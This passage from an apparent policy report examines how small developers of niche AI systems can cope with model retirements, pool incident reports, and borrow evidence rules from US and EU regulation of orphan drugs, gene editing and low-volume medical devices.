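Small developers usually rent their model, and the company that runs it decides when to withdraw it. The table gives the main providers' terms, taken from AWS's *Model lifecycle* and the equivalent pages from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Microsoft's terms date from May 2026 and the rest from October to December. Google's notice periods come from recent cases in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

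| Service | Notice | What happens at the end | Danger for a small developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Requests fail | Cloud companies that run the models themselves set other dates |
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for most models, 3 for specialised ones, perhaps 2 weeks for previews | Requests fail | Fine-tuned versions close with the base model |
| Gemini API (Google) | Between two weeks and a month in recent cases | Google sends requests to another model | The system keeps running on a model nobody has tested |
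| Foundry (Microsoft) | End date set at launch, usually 18 months ahead, with a reminder at least 60 days before | Standard deployments move to a newer model, unless the customer has turned this off | No extensions |
| Bedrock (AWS) | 6 months for most models, 45 days for others | Requests fail | During the notice period, customers may lose access after 15 days without use |

These terms can be less reliable than they look. OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 instead of six. On 18 September 2026 Google wrote that its Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated, then deprecated two of them on 2 November and redirected their traffic on 1 December. Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash when the older model had been out for eight weeks.

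Resellers and smaller hosts may give even less time. T-Systems' *Scheduled for Retirement* gives 30 November 2026 as the last day for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic will keep until at least July 2027. DigitalOcean gives 14 days' notice. GitHub (2026) closed its entire model-hosting service on 30 July, about a month after telling customers. It scheduled two short interruptions beforehand so that customers could see what would break.

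A small developer cannot retest at this speed. The customs agent's side-by-side trial needed 750 shipments, which take three months to come in. Only about 500 come in over sixty days, and about 115 over two weeks. The firm should start a trial when a promising replacement comes out, rather than wait for the old model's retirement notice. If time runs out, it can run the new model on archived shipments and have a clerk approve every declaration until the trial is complete.

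Where the firm has a choice, it should name an exact model version and turn off automatic upgrades. The agent will then stop working when that version is retired instead of silently switching to another model, which is safer as long as clerks can still do the work. On 31 March 2026 Microsoft moved standard deployments of two GPT-4o versions to GPT-5.1. A customer who had missed the notice would have been running GPT-5.1 with test results from GPT-4o.

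Fine-tuned systems are harder to move. OpenAI will accept no new self-service fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027, so a developer that tuned a model there can keep using it until OpenAI shuts down the base model, but can't tune a successor through the same service. To replace the model, the developer would have to repeat the tuning and all the tests elsewhere. OpenAI also scheduled its tool for storing and running evaluations to close on 30 November 2026, which is a good reason to keep test questions and grades in ordinary files.

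Hosts retire open-weight models too. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* lists many small ones, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B, that are scheduled to leave Bedrock on 30 March 2027. A developer that has saved the weights can run the model on another computer, but then has to maintain and secure that computer.

### Changed documents and missing owners

Updating a connected document can change the product as much as a new model does. If a health ministry halves the maximum dose in a leaflet, the assistant may still find the old leaflet, or combine it with the new one. The developer should list every document with its date and owner, record a fingerprint of each file, and, when a file changes, rerun the test questions that depend on it. If ten questions depend on the leaflet, a clinician can grade the new answers in about 50 minutes, which costs $125.

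The small vendor may close. If the adviser runs on a rented model, it will stop when nobody pays the bill. If it runs on a computer at each dairy, it may go on answering for years, with manuals that nobody updates and no engineer reading its answers about pipework. The second case is more dangerous because technicians will see no difference.

The dairies can protect themselves with a contract that lets a third party, such as their trade association, hold copies of the weights, instructions, documents, tests and assurance case, and pass them to another developer. Someone should try to restore the adviser from these copies once a year. If this takes four hours, it averages 20 minutes a month. The adviser should also have an expiry date, after which it shows only the approved manual until a named person renews the adviser.

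### Pooling reports from many small systems

If twelve freight firms with similar agents pooled their records, they would have 3,000 declarations a month, enough to reveal a problem that one firm alone would need a year to detect. Patient registries for rare diseases and manufacturers' defect reports for light aircraft pool experience in much the same way. But pooling helps only with faults that the systems share, such as flaws in a common base model or tariff database. A rise in errors at one firm, caused by its own invoices, would not show in the total.

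Each firm must also report how often it used its agent. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that the number of reported incidents depends on how readily people report, how much they use the system, and how often a use does harm. Ten reports from firms that filed 3,000 declarations represent a rate 100 times higher than ten reports from firms that filed 300,000.

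Public incident databases don't yet provide this kind of monitoring. The OECD's monitor, which collects news articles, listed about 14,857 AI incidents and hazards in May 2026. The AI Incident Database is smaller and has human editors. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the database added 109 records between February and April 2026, many of them older cases it had missed in media outside the English-speaking world. The database's records identify the developer, the deployer, the system and those harmed, but don't include how many times the system was used.

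The database's rules also leave out most of what a small firm could usefully share. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) limits entries to publicly documented cases of harm or near harm. An error that a built-in safeguard stops usually doesn't count, and neither does a wrong answer that nobody relied on. If the program that recalculates customs values blocks a false declaration, the freight firm has learned something valuable, but the database will probably not record it.

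Legal duties to report are even narrower. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of high-risk systems must report a death within 10 days and most other serious incidents within 15, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that the definition covers harm that has happened, not near misses. The authorities that receive these reports have no duty to combine or publish them. California's law, and New York's from 2027, apply only to a few developers of the most advanced models. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports.

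Small firms probably under-report AI incidents more than large ones, although nobody seems to have measured the difference. Mengesha and colleagues list six steps before an incident enters a public database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, record it and disclose it, and then the database's maintainers have to find the report and accept it as in scope. If half of the incidents that reached each step got through it, fewer than 2% would enter the database. A dairy with no safety staff may fail at the second step, by blaming the technician. A freight firm may fail at the fourth, since it could lose customers and be fined if it disclosed the incident. Journalists are also less likely to find incidents at small firms. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that databases built on media coverage over-represent large, English-speaking companies.

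Fear of blame discourages incident reporting even in aviation, which has a long tradition of it. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites interviews in which pilots working in Greece described how blame, stigma and career worries suppress reports. Anonymity is harder to protect in a small market. A report about ammonia advice at a small dairy immediately identifies the developer, and everyone in a 40-person firm knows who handled the shipment.

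A trade association could run a confidential scheme in which members report harm and near misses, along with their model version and number of uses per month. The form should take no more than 15 minutes. The association would remove names and warn all members when two of them report the same fault. It could also estimate how many errors go unreported by comparing two lists. Suppose clerks record 20 errors in a year, customers complain about 10, and five errors appear on both lists. The clerks caught half of the errors that customers noticed. If the two groups notice errors independently, the clerks caught about half of all errors, so the total is about 40, and about 15 of them are on neither list.

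## How medicines for rare diseases are approved

Companies that develop medicines for rare diseases face the same problem as the refrigeration adviser's developer, but with much larger sums. Clinical trials cost millions whether 2,000 people or two million will take the medicine. Before 1983, most companies avoided developing such medicines, and fewer than ten developed by industry reached the US market in the preceding decade. By the end of 2010, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved 362, according to the trade publication CenterWatch.

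### What the Orphan Drug Act pays for

Congress passed the Orphan Drug Act in 1983 to encourage companies to develop medicines for rare diseases. A medicine that qualifies under the act is called an orphan drug. The National Academies' *Rare Diseases and Orphan Products* (2010) lists the main incentives: federal grants for clinical trials, a tax credit for half the cost of clinical testing, and seven years of market exclusivity, during which the FDA won't approve a competitor's version of the same drug for the same disease. Congress cut the tax credit to 25% starting in 2018. Companies are also exempt from the FDA's application fee, which is now more than $4 million.

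Exclusivity is probably the most valuable of these incentives, because a company without a direct competitor can charge enough to cover the cost of its trials. If trials cost $100 million and 2,000 patients take the medicine for seven years, the cost is $7,143 per patient per year, compared with about $7 for a medicine with two million patients. The tax credit lowers the first figure only to $5,357.

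*Changing the Paradigm for the Treatment and Development of New Therapies* gives the thresholds for a rare disease. The US limit is fewer than 200,000 patients, or more if the company can't expect to recover its costs from US sales. The EU limit is 5 people in 10,000, and the disease must be life-threatening or chronically debilitating. The two limits are close, since 200,000 people are about 6 in 10,000 of today's US population. The EU's law, Regulation 141/2000, introduced ten years of exclusivity, compared with seven in the US. It also requires that patients have no satisfactory treatment already, or that the new medicine brings them a significant benefit over the existing one.

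The Act's incentives pay for evidence, or let the seller charge for it, but they do not change what a company has to prove. An orphan drug still needs "substantial evidence" that it works and enough information to show it is safe for its stated use. But the FDA has discretion over what counts as substantial, and it considers how hard it is to find patients. For this reason, Aaron Kesselheim and two colleagues, in a passage that CenterWatch quotes, thought orphan drugs "likely to qualify for lower approval standards."

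### How much less evidence there is

Kesselheim (2011) compared the main trials of 15 orphan and 12 other cancer drugs that the FDA approved between 2004 and 2010. The median orphan trial gave the drug to 96 patients, against 290 for the others. Only 30% of the orphan trials randomly assigned patients to treatments, against 80% of the others. Serious adverse events were also more common in the orphan trials (48% against 36%), though this may reflect how ill the patients were rather than the drugs.

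Later comparisons found similar gaps in size. *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* covers 498 medicines approved in the EU, and *Evidence available and used by the Food and Drug Administration* covers 368 approved in the US. *Clinical Trial Evidence Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval* covers cancer treatments, and *Raising Orphans* covers non-cancer treatments.

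| Medicines compared | What the figures count | Orphan | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU approvals, 2011–2023 | Median patients studied per medicine | 333 | 1,787 |
| US approvals, 2016–2023 | Median participants per trial | 65 | 150 |
| US cancer approvals, 2000–2016 | Median participants per trial | 152 | 435 |
| US approvals except cancer, 2001–2011 | Participants per medicine | 390 | 2,566 |

The second row seems to include every registered trial of each drug, not just those that led to approval, so its figures are low for both groups.

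Studies disagree on whether these small trials are also badly designed. *Raising Orphans* found that orphan drugs were tested on far fewer participants than other drugs, but that their trials were randomised and blinded about as often (blinding means that patients or doctors don't know who got which treatment). *Quality and quantity of data used by Health Canada* found that orphan trials were randomised less often and relied more on surrogate outcomes. These are measurements, such as a protein level, that stand in for whether patients feel better or live longer. Cancer researchers often do without randomisation even for common diseases. Of 100 cancer approvals in the US comparison, 44 were not supported by a randomised trial.

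*Does randomization matter in rare disease clinical trials* counted 8,802 rare-disease trials in the EU and US and set aside 3,323 that had only one group of patients. Of the rest, 48% were randomised and 12% were not, and the records for most of the others did not specify. At least 30% of all the trials were therefore randomised, so researchers can evidently randomise trials with few patients.

This matters for niche AI because good test design often costs little. The engineer who grades answers from the refrigeration adviser and its base model can do so without knowing which model wrote which answer. This requires no extra questions and almost no extra money, so a small market doesn't justify skipping it.

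### What a small trial can miss

Suppose a medicine kills one patient in 500. By the formula for clean tests, a company that studies n patients has a (1 − 1/500)ⁿ chance of seeing no such deaths. That chance is 3% with 1,787 patients, the EU median for ordinary medicines, and 51% with 333, the median for orphan drugs. If the company sees no such deaths, the first ones happen after approval, among patients who believed the medicine had already been tested for this danger.

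*Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* followed 214 orphan drugs that the FDA approved between 1999 and 2018, for a median of 6.7 years. The labels of 69% of the drugs later changed for safety reasons, and 14.5% of the drugs had severe safety events. The FDA withdrew none of the drugs over safety, suspended one, and added a new boxed warning, its most prominent kind, to eight.

The low number of safety actions on orphan drugs may be reassuring, but *Thirty Years of Orphan Drug Legislation and the Development of Drugs* offers another explanation: few people take these drugs, so doctors have fewer chances to notice harm. The freight firm has the same difficulty telling whether its agent has got worse.

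The US regulator, the FDA, approved the gene therapy Elevidys for a wider group of patients than its trials had mainly tested. Elevidys, made by the US company Sarepta, treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. It uses a modified virus to carry a shortened gene for a missing muscle protein into the patient's cells. The FDA first approved it in June 2023, for four- and five-year-olds who could still walk, because treated patients' muscles produced the shortened protein. A later randomised trial missed its main goal, an improvement in movement. In June 2024 the FDA nevertheless widened the approval to older boys, including those who could no longer walk, few of whom had been in the trials.

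In 2025 two teenagers who could not walk died of acute liver failure after treatment with Elevidys, a Sarepta gene therapy. A third patient died the same way in a trial of another Sarepta gene therapy that used the same type of virus. The FDA announced on 18 July that it had asked Sarepta to stop distributing Elevidys. Sarepta refused at first, then paused shipments a few days later. Within the month the FDA allowed treatment to resume for patients who could walk, and in November it limited the approval to those patients and added a boxed warning about liver failure.

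Doctors already knew that Elevidys could injure the liver, so small trials don't fully explain the deaths. The FDA had used limited evidence to approve the drug for a group of patients that the evidence barely covered. A developer does the same when it tests an AI adviser on modern compressors and sells it to dairies with old ones.

### The plausible mechanism framework

Some mutations are so rare that even a trial with 65 patients is impossible. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a gene editor designed for his mutations alone. BioSpace's *FDA's Bespoke Pathway To Focus on Gene Editing and RNA-Based Treatments* links his case to a new approval route that FDA leaders first outlined that November. The FDA gave the details in February 2026 in its draft guidance, *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework*.

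Despite the name, companies need more than a plausible explanation of how a treatment works. The legal standard stays the same, but the FDA expects that companies could meet it with one well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as laboratory proof that the treatment reached its target. The first trial in people may also be the main one. The draft deals mainly with gene editing and with antisense oligonucleotides, short strands of genetic material that change how a cell reads a gene. FDA leaders have also been moving away from expecting two trials more generally. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) quotes them as writing that "over-reliance on two trials no longer makes sense".

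The company must first show that a particular genetic fault causes the disease, confirm that the patient has that fault, and estimate how many other people have it. It must also explain why a randomised trial isn't feasible.

Next, the company needs a treatment aimed at that fault, or at a well-understood step between the fault and the symptoms. Before treating anyone, it tests the treatment in suitable cells or animals. For a gene editor, it measures how often the editor makes the intended change and looks for changes elsewhere in the genome, which could cause cancer or other damage.

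After treating a patient, the company has to confirm that the treatment acted on its target, for example by measuring the protein that the repaired gene should produce. The FDA accepts that some of the most direct measurements may not be possible in the brain.

The company must then show that patients did better than they would have without treatment. For this it needs the disease's natural history, a record of how the disease usually develops in untreated patients. It should also begin recording each patient's condition as soon as it identifies the patient, while it is still making the medicine, and keep using the same measurements after treatment.

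Results from a few patients can be convincing if the disease is predictable and the effect is large. Suppose none of 30 untreated children with a disease ever learned to sit, but three of four treated children did. By the 3/n rule, an untreated child's chance of learning to sit is probably below 10%. Even at 10%, three or more of four children would learn by luck only 0.4% of the time. Suppose instead that the disease progresses slowly, the treatment is meant to stop it, and 40% of untreated children stay stable for a year. Three or more of four children would then stay stable by luck 18% of the time. Both examples are invented and assume that the treated children resemble the untreated ones.

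Comparing treated patients with natural-history data assumes that the two groups are similar, and that assumption is often the weak point. The data usually come from a patient registry, a collection of records from people with the same disease. The families who join may be those who live near a specialist hospital or whose children have milder symptoms. Ordinary care may also have improved since the older records, which would make a new treatment look better than it is. The FDA therefore wants the company to show that other treatments or natural variation can't reasonably explain the improvement.

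The freight firm can use its 3,000 archived declarations as a kind of registry. A clerk can recheck a sample to estimate how often staff filed false values before the firm began using the agent. Many small developers probably never record this baseline, and without it nobody can tell whether ten false declarations a year is an improvement.

The last part is follow-up after approval. The FDA expects only limited safety data at approval and says it will likely require more afterwards. For gene-editing products, its existing guidance recommends up to 15 years of follow-up. If the company won approval on a surrogate measurement that only probably predicts benefit, it must then run a study to verify the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if the study fails or the company unduly delays it. The FDA also encourages companies to ask patients for permission to share their data, so that data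 from one small trial can be used in the next.

### How one product's evidence can support the next

The larger saving comes from reusing evidence. A gene editor has parts that a company can change separately. A protein makes the edit, a guide RNA (a short sequence that matches the target) directs it to the right place, and a delivery vehicle, such as a virus or a tiny fat particle, carries them into cells. Two children with different mutations in the same gene may need different guides but can use the same protein and delivery vehicle.

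In June 2026 the FDA proposed draft rules for what a company may reuse. Tobolowsky (2026) analyses them in a legal blog post, *Leveraging Prior Knowledge*.

| Evidence from an earlier product | Can the next product use it? |
|---|---|
| Where the delivery vehicle travels in the body | Possibly, if the vehicles are similar enough |
| Absence of the vehicle from the ovaries and testes | Possibly, and the company may then skip some reproductive tests |
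| Safe doses and what to monitor in patients | Possibly, as a guide to the new trial |
| Methods for finding unintended edits | Possibly, if the editors work the same way |
| How well the editor and guide make the intended change | No, the company tests each combination in human cells |

In October the FDA proposed going further (Jensen, 2026, *FDA unveils guidance for ‘plug and play’ gene therapies*). According to a summary by the Michigan trade association MichBio, *FDA Proposes a Path for Personalized Gene Editing*, a company would define in advance which parts of its treatment may vary and how far, for instance which guide RNAs it may use. The FDA calls these boundaries an "individualized feature space". After approval, the company could add a new version inside the boundaries on laboratory evidence, without another clinical trial. It would still check each combination of guide and editor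 for unintended edits. It would need the FDA's approval before widening the boundaries, and a change that brought significant new risks could require a new application.

*The FDA's Feature Space Turns Gene Editing Into a Platform Business* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) says that the versions a company tries in patients should represent the full range it wants to cover. It also reports that Beam Therapeutics, a gene-editing company, expects each new version to need about 10% of a full development package. If so, ten versions would cost about 1.9 times as much as one, rather than ten times. This is Beam's forecast about its own business, and nobody has yet put a version through the process.

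A part shared by several therapies can also spread harm among them. The FDA had given Sarepta a platform designation, which is meant to help a company reuse its data, for the type of virus used in its muscle therapies. The agency revoked the designation on the day it announced the three deaths, because it no longer had enough evidence that other drugs could use the virus without added danger.

### Status and critics

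All of this is still provisional, and even final guidance would not be binding. The FDA's page listed the February guidance as a draft in June 2026, and no final version seems to have followed by early December. The comment period for the October draft, *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (FDA, 2026), closed on 27 November.

Some critics worry that the framework will be extended to more common diseases. Holly Fernandez Lynch and Steven Joffe of the University of Pennsylvania support it for treatments that only one or a few patients can use. But in their comment to the FDA, which appears in Penn LDI's *Refining FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), they point out that agency leaders have talked about using it more widely. The draft exempts companies from a randomised trial because too few patients exist. That reason doesn't apply where there are enough patients, and a small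 uncontrolled trial would then just be weaker evidence.

Others think the framework will help too few people. The law firm Arnold & Porter expects many rare diseases to fall outside it until somebody has established their natural history (*FDA Advances a Plausible Mechanism Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development*, 2026). ISPE (2026), a society of researchers who study the effects of medicines in large populations, objects that the draft assumes natural history data exist. Friends of Cancer Research's *US FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework May Exclude Patients It Aims To Help* reports that patient groups want treatments that only slow a disease to qualify too. That is hard because, as the calculation above shows, a slowdown in four patients is hard to distinguish from chance.

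Tobolowsky has doubts about the reviewers, who have tended to refuse companies' requests to rely on knowledge from elsewhere and can always decide that two products are not similar enough. A company may also struggle to use a competitor's data without permission, because the FDA has not clarified when knowledge is public enough for anyone to rely on.

### How far niche AI can copy this

**Exclusivity.** With seven years of exclusive sales, the refrigeration developer could recover the cost of a $60,000 round of testing at $143 per dairy per year instead of $1,000, but few rented models last that long. The developer also couldn't charge what a drug company can. Sarepta priced Elevidys at $3.2 million per patient, and insurers or governments pay most such bills. *Variation in US Private Health Plans’ Coverage of Orphan Drugs* (2019) found that these plans restrict coverage of orphan drugs less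 often than of other drugs (30% of the time against 47%). A dairy pays with its own money, and its technicians can always go back to the manual, so it won't pay more than $1,670 a year for an adviser that saves it that much.

Exclusivity also rewards testing only because medicines must be approved before they can be sold. In most industries, developers can sell an AI adviser without testing it. If a government granted exclusive rights without requiring evidence of safety, it would reward the first seller and might keep out a safer competitor. Grants and tax credits are easier to copy. A 25% credit would cut the cost of testing the adviser from $1,000 to $750 per dairy without removing any tests, though a developer with no profits would need the credit in cash.

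**Platform evidence.** Reusing a base model's test results looks much like reusing data on a delivery vehicle, but the effects of fine-tuning are harder to trace than those of a new guide RNA. When a company swaps one guide RNA for another, scientists know what the new sequence should match, so they can search the genome for similar sequences and check those places for unintended edits. A developer who fine-tunes a model has no such list of places to check. The experiments on fine-tuning showed that even the random seed can noticeably change how many harmful requests a model complies with. A few laboratory checks and the base model's record are therefore not enough evidence to put a fine-tuned adviser on the market.

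The comparison works better for a product whose weights never change. A developer could fix the model version, the instructions and the search software, and let only the connected manuals vary. After full tests with manuals for several kinds of plant, it might add a brewery's manual and test it with only a few dozen new questions. Two of the FDA's conditions would be worth keeping. The manuals in the full tests should cover the whole range of plants the developer means to serve, and the earlier results should not cover a new model version. This proposal rests on an analogy, and somebody would have to test whether results carry over from one manual to another.

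The FDA can accept a trial with only a few patients because a large benefit shows up quickly. A trial with four technicians might likewise be enough to show that the adviser saves a lot of time, but not that it rarely gives a dangerous answer.

In the February draft, the FDA accepts more risk when a disease is severe and has few or no treatments. A parent whose child will otherwise die may reasonably accept a treatment that four people have tried. The dairy has a manual, a telephone and an experienced engineer, so it loses little by waiting for better evidence. The case for accepting risk is somewhat stronger for the health assistant, because some of its users have no doctor who speaks their language, but they can still check doses with a leaflet or a nurse. Patients in a trial also give informed consent, while the dairy's neighbours, who would breathe the ammonia from a badly opened pipe,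 have not.

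## How medical devices made in small numbers are approved

A US company must show that a drug for a rare disease works before selling it, but may not have to show this for a medical device for a rare condition. The law lets companies sell such devices with weaker evidence, and in return restricts where hospitals can use them and how much the seller can earn. The EU has no equivalent law, though it lets hospitals make devices for their own patients.

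### The US humanitarian device exemption

A company normally needs premarket approval to sell a high-risk device, such as a heart implant, in the US. To get it, the company must give the FDA evidence that provides reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. In 1990 Congress created the humanitarian device exemption for devices whose market is too small to pay for that evidence. According to the FDA's *Humanitarian Device Exemption*, the exemption covers devices for conditions that affect no more than 8,000 people in the US per year. Until 2016 the limit was fewer than 4,000.

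The company must show "probable benefit" rather than prove effectiveness. Under the FDA's *Humanitarian Device Exemption (HDE) Program* (2019), this means the evidence must let the agency reasonably conclude that patients are likely to benefit. The probable benefit must outweigh the risk, taking other treatments into account, and no comparable device may be available unless it is also exempt or still experimental. Laboratory tests, animal studies and computer models can replace some of the clinical evidence. The FDA expects more uncertainty when there are fewer patients. It charges no fee, and its review takes 75 days instead of 180.

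In exchange, the company accepts several restrictions:

- Except in an emergency, a hospital can't use the device until its ethics board or another suitable committee has approved it. The committee can approve the device once for the whole hospital and need not review each patient.
- The label must state that nobody has demonstrated the device's effectiveness for this use, as the FDA's *Getting a Humanitarian Use Device to Market* explains.
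- The price can't exceed the cost of research, development, manufacture and distribution. If it is over $250, an accountant or a company officer must confirm this.
- The company must report regularly on sales, clinical experience and whether the condition is still rare enough.

The FDA doesn't require doctors to get patients' informed consent to ordinary treatment with an exempt device, though a hospital committee may insist that patients receive certain information.

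The ban on profit has large exceptions. A company may profit if the device treats or diagnoses a condition that occurs in children and is labeled for use in children, or if developing it for children is impossible, highly impracticable or unsafe. The FDA then sets an annual distribution number, which is 8,000 times the number of devices one patient needs in a year. If each patient needs two, the company can sell 16,000 a year at a profit and any beyond that only at cost.

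Neither figure strictly limits how many people receive the device. The 8,000 figure refers to people with the condition, and the distribution number limits only profit. A device that qualified throughout a ten-year period could reach 80,000 people. Exposure stays low mainly because the condition is rare, and its rarity depends on how narrowly the company describes it.

The limit can still matter, as it did for two heart devices that closed a small hole between the upper chambers of the heart in people who had suffered strokes. Their manufacturers gave up the exemptions in October 2006, after concluding with the FDA that more than 4,000 people a year fitted the approved description. One device, the Amplatzer PFO Occluder, received full approval ten years later, after a randomised trial.

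### The custom device exemption

Some patients need a device that nobody else will use. A manufacturer can make one to a doctor's order without premarket approval if no available device will do and a clinical study would be impractical. It can't advertise the device, and it may supply no more than five units of each type a year.

The FDA interprets the limit of five units a year as five new cases a year. Its *Custom Device Exemption* (2014) gives the example of a manufacturer that makes an implant in four sizes so that the surgeon can choose the best fit. If the surgeon destroys or returns the three unused implants, the case counts as one unit. Otherwise all four sizes count, and the manufacturer has one unit left for the year. Two knee implants for the same patient count as one unit if the doctor orders them together.

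The FDA also stops manufacturers from evading the limit with trivial variations on a device. It treats devices as the same type if they don't differ significantly in purpose, design, materials or anything else that affects safety and effectiveness.

Custom devices are exempt from premarket approval and mandatory performance standards, but not from the rules on quality control, labelling, registration and incident reports. These rules matter because even if all five patients do well, the true failure rate could be as high as 45%, by the earlier formula for clean tests. The exemption therefore protects patients by limiting how many face the risk and by controlling how the manufacturer works.

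### What happened to the exempt devices

Few devices have been approved under the humanitarian exemption. *FDA provides transparency and clarity on the HDE pathway* (Healthcare Purchasing News, 2019) put the total at 76 in September 2019. *Medical device development and innovation for rare and pediatric populations* (Dooms, O'Connor and colleagues, 2026) put it at 87 by April 2026, or about three a year since 1997. By comparison, the FDA approved about 13 orphan drugs a year between 1983 and 2010.

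Raising the patient limit might not help much. Japan has little more than a third of the US population, and its rules cover devices for fewer than 50,000 patients. It has authorised 32, almost exactly the US rate per person. The two countries differ in many other ways, but money is probably a larger obstacle than the definition of rarity. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Payor Coverage of Medical Devices Approved Under FDA's Humanitarian Device Exemption* (2014) notes that insurers and public health programmes don't always pay for exempt devices. Respondents to a US survey described by Dooms and colleagues also named research costs and the demands of ethics boards as obstacles.

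The evidence behind the exempt devices is hard for outsiders to judge. MedTech Dive reports on a study in *JAMA Network Open* that examined 71 applications from 1996 to 2017 and had to exclude more than half. Many device trials have only one group of patients, so the result depends on whom the company compares them with. The doctors who did the study found so little public information about these choices that they asked the FDA to be more open.

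The FDA's *Listing of CDRH Humanitarian Device Exemptions* notes that three devices later moved to full premarket approval, one gained clearance through the simpler route for moderate-risk devices, and five left the programme, including the two heart devices. The list doesn't note the full approval in 2017 of the Berlin Heart EXCOR, a heart pump for children, so its count of three full approvals is too low. It also leaves out recalls, so it can't show whether exempt devices are less safe than others.

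Some devices first allowed under the exemption have later moved to other forms of authorization. The titanium rib, which surgeons implant in children whose chests are too small or misshapen for normal breathing, received an exemption in 2004 and later the simpler clearance. The National Academies credit its development to public and charitable grants, and to two manufacturers who took part out of interest in children's health rather than for profit. Medtronic's Melody heart valve went from an exemption in 2010 to full approval.

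In 2005, the FDA granted an exemption for Wingspan, a stent for narrowed arteries in the brain, after a small study without a comparison group suggested a probable benefit. The exemption covered patients whom medicines had failed to help. In a randomised trial of 451 patients, reported in 2011, 14.7% of those who received the stent had a stroke or died within 30 days, compared with 5.8% of those who received only medical treatment. The trial didn't require that medicines had already failed, so its patients differed from those covered by the exemption, but the FDA still narrowed the approved use in 2012.

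A manufacturer can also lose interest in a device while patients are still using it. *Orphan medical devices* (Akodad, Haon and colleagues, 2026) describes the example of the Argus II, an electronic implant that gives some blind people limited vision. Its manufacturer discontinued it, and the exemption did not require anyone to keep supporting patients who already had the implant.

### The EU's three routes

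Article 5(5) of the EU's Medical Device Regulation lets a hospital or other health institution make a device and use it on its own patients without a notified body's certificate. The device must still meet the regulation's general safety requirements. The institution must work under a quality management system, explain why no equivalent device on the market meets its patients' needs, publish a declaration about the device, and review its experience of using it. It may not make devices on an industrial scale or transfer them to another legal entity.

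In the EU, a manufacturer can make a custom-made device for one patient to a written prescription that specifies its design. The device needs no CE mark, the label that shows a product meets EU requirements. Unlike the US, the EU doesn't limit the number of patients per year, but each device needs its own prescription, and mass-produced devices don't qualify.

In June 2024, the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group published guidance on orphan devices, which are devices for rare conditions (MDCG 2024-10). According to a European Commission page, the condition must affect no more than 12,000 people in the EU per year, and either the alternatives must be insufficient or the device must be expected to bring a clinical benefit over them. A device for a small subgroup of a more common disease can also qualify, according to the regulatory professionals' society RAPS. Akodad and colleagues explain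 that an orphan device can reach the market with limited clinical data if the manufacturer commits to collecting more afterwards. The guidance isn't binding, and it offers no funding or reduced fees.

| Route | Limit | What replaces full evidence |
|---|---|---|
| US humanitarian exemption | Condition affects at most 8,000 people a year | Probable benefit, and a hospital committee's approval |
| US custom device | Five new cases a year for each type | A doctor's order, quality rules and a yearly report |
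| EU in-house device | One health institution | The institution's own documentation and review |
| EU custom-made device | One patient per prescription | The prescription and the manufacturer's statement |
| EU orphan guidance | Condition affects at most 12,000 people a year | Limited data before sale and more afterwards |

### When certification became more expensive

The Medical Device Regulation, which took effect in May 2021, created a natural experiment by raising manufacturers' fixed costs. It requires more clinical evidence than the old rules, and manufacturers of most existing devices must obtain new certificates by 2027 or 2028, regardless of how many they sell.

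Suppose a new certificate costs €100,000 and lasts five years. To recover the cost, a manufacturer that sells 100,000 catheters a year must add 20 cents to the price of each. One that sells 100 a year, for newborns with a rare heart defect, must add €200, and it may reasonably decide to stop making them.

Low-volume devices seem to be leaving the market. Akodad and colleagues cite early reports that these devices are disproportionately likely to fail recertification or be withdrawn voluntarily. Dooms and colleagues warn of shortages of some orphan devices, and blame rising assessment costs, demands for clinical data and difficulty in getting an appointment with a notified body. Neither group gives a full count of devices before and after the regulation, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Both groups also want special rules for orphan devices. Some of the withdrawn products may have been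 obsolete or unsafe, in which case the regulation worked as intended. But a high fixed cost can also remove safe products that sell in small numbers, such as catheters for newborns.

The European Commission proposed changes on 16 December 2025. Trevino writes in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* that the proposal would end fixed five-year recertification. If the €100,000 certificate lasted 15 years, its cost per newborn catheter would fall from €200 to €67. The proposal would also create a legal definition of an orphan device and let older orphan devices stay on the market.

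The reform was not yet law in early December 2026. The European Parliament's health committee had largely kept the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament was due to vote that month (Redacción Médica, *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos*, 2026). In *Medizinprodukte*, TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing organisations, warned that the member states' version would reduce independent checks and so create safety gaps. Its members sell such checks, but the concern is reasonable, because a certificate that never expires gives outsiders fewer occasions to notice that a device has got worse.

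### Does the hospital route suit AI?

The in-house route looks like a good model for the freight firm's customs agent. The firm has its own records to test on, its staff see the results, and it pays most of the fines for false declarations. It could easily meet similar conditions by documenting why no existing product is suitable, following a quality system, reviewing errors and not supplying the agent to other firms.

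A hospital usually controls the design of the device it makes, while the freight firm rents a model that its supplier may replace at short notice. An in-house exemption for AI would therefore have to cover a named model version and lapse when the version changes.

The more important difference is that when a hospital's own device fails, it injures a patient, not the hospital. The same is true of a hospital's own AI system for deciding which patients to see first. An organisation that builds its own system knows it better, and hospitals that built their own predictive models were more likely to evaluate them. But building the system doesn't make the organisation bear the losses when it fails. A regulator could let the freight firm judge its own evidence, but should require a hospital to get approval from people who don't answer to the system's developers.

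The refrigeration adviser wouldn't qualify, because its developer sells it to 60 dairies. A dairy that built its own adviser would qualify, but only until it gave a copy to another dairy. The dairy could do that in minutes by copying a file, whereas a hospital that wants to share an implant has to make another one.

### What a capped exemption for AI would need

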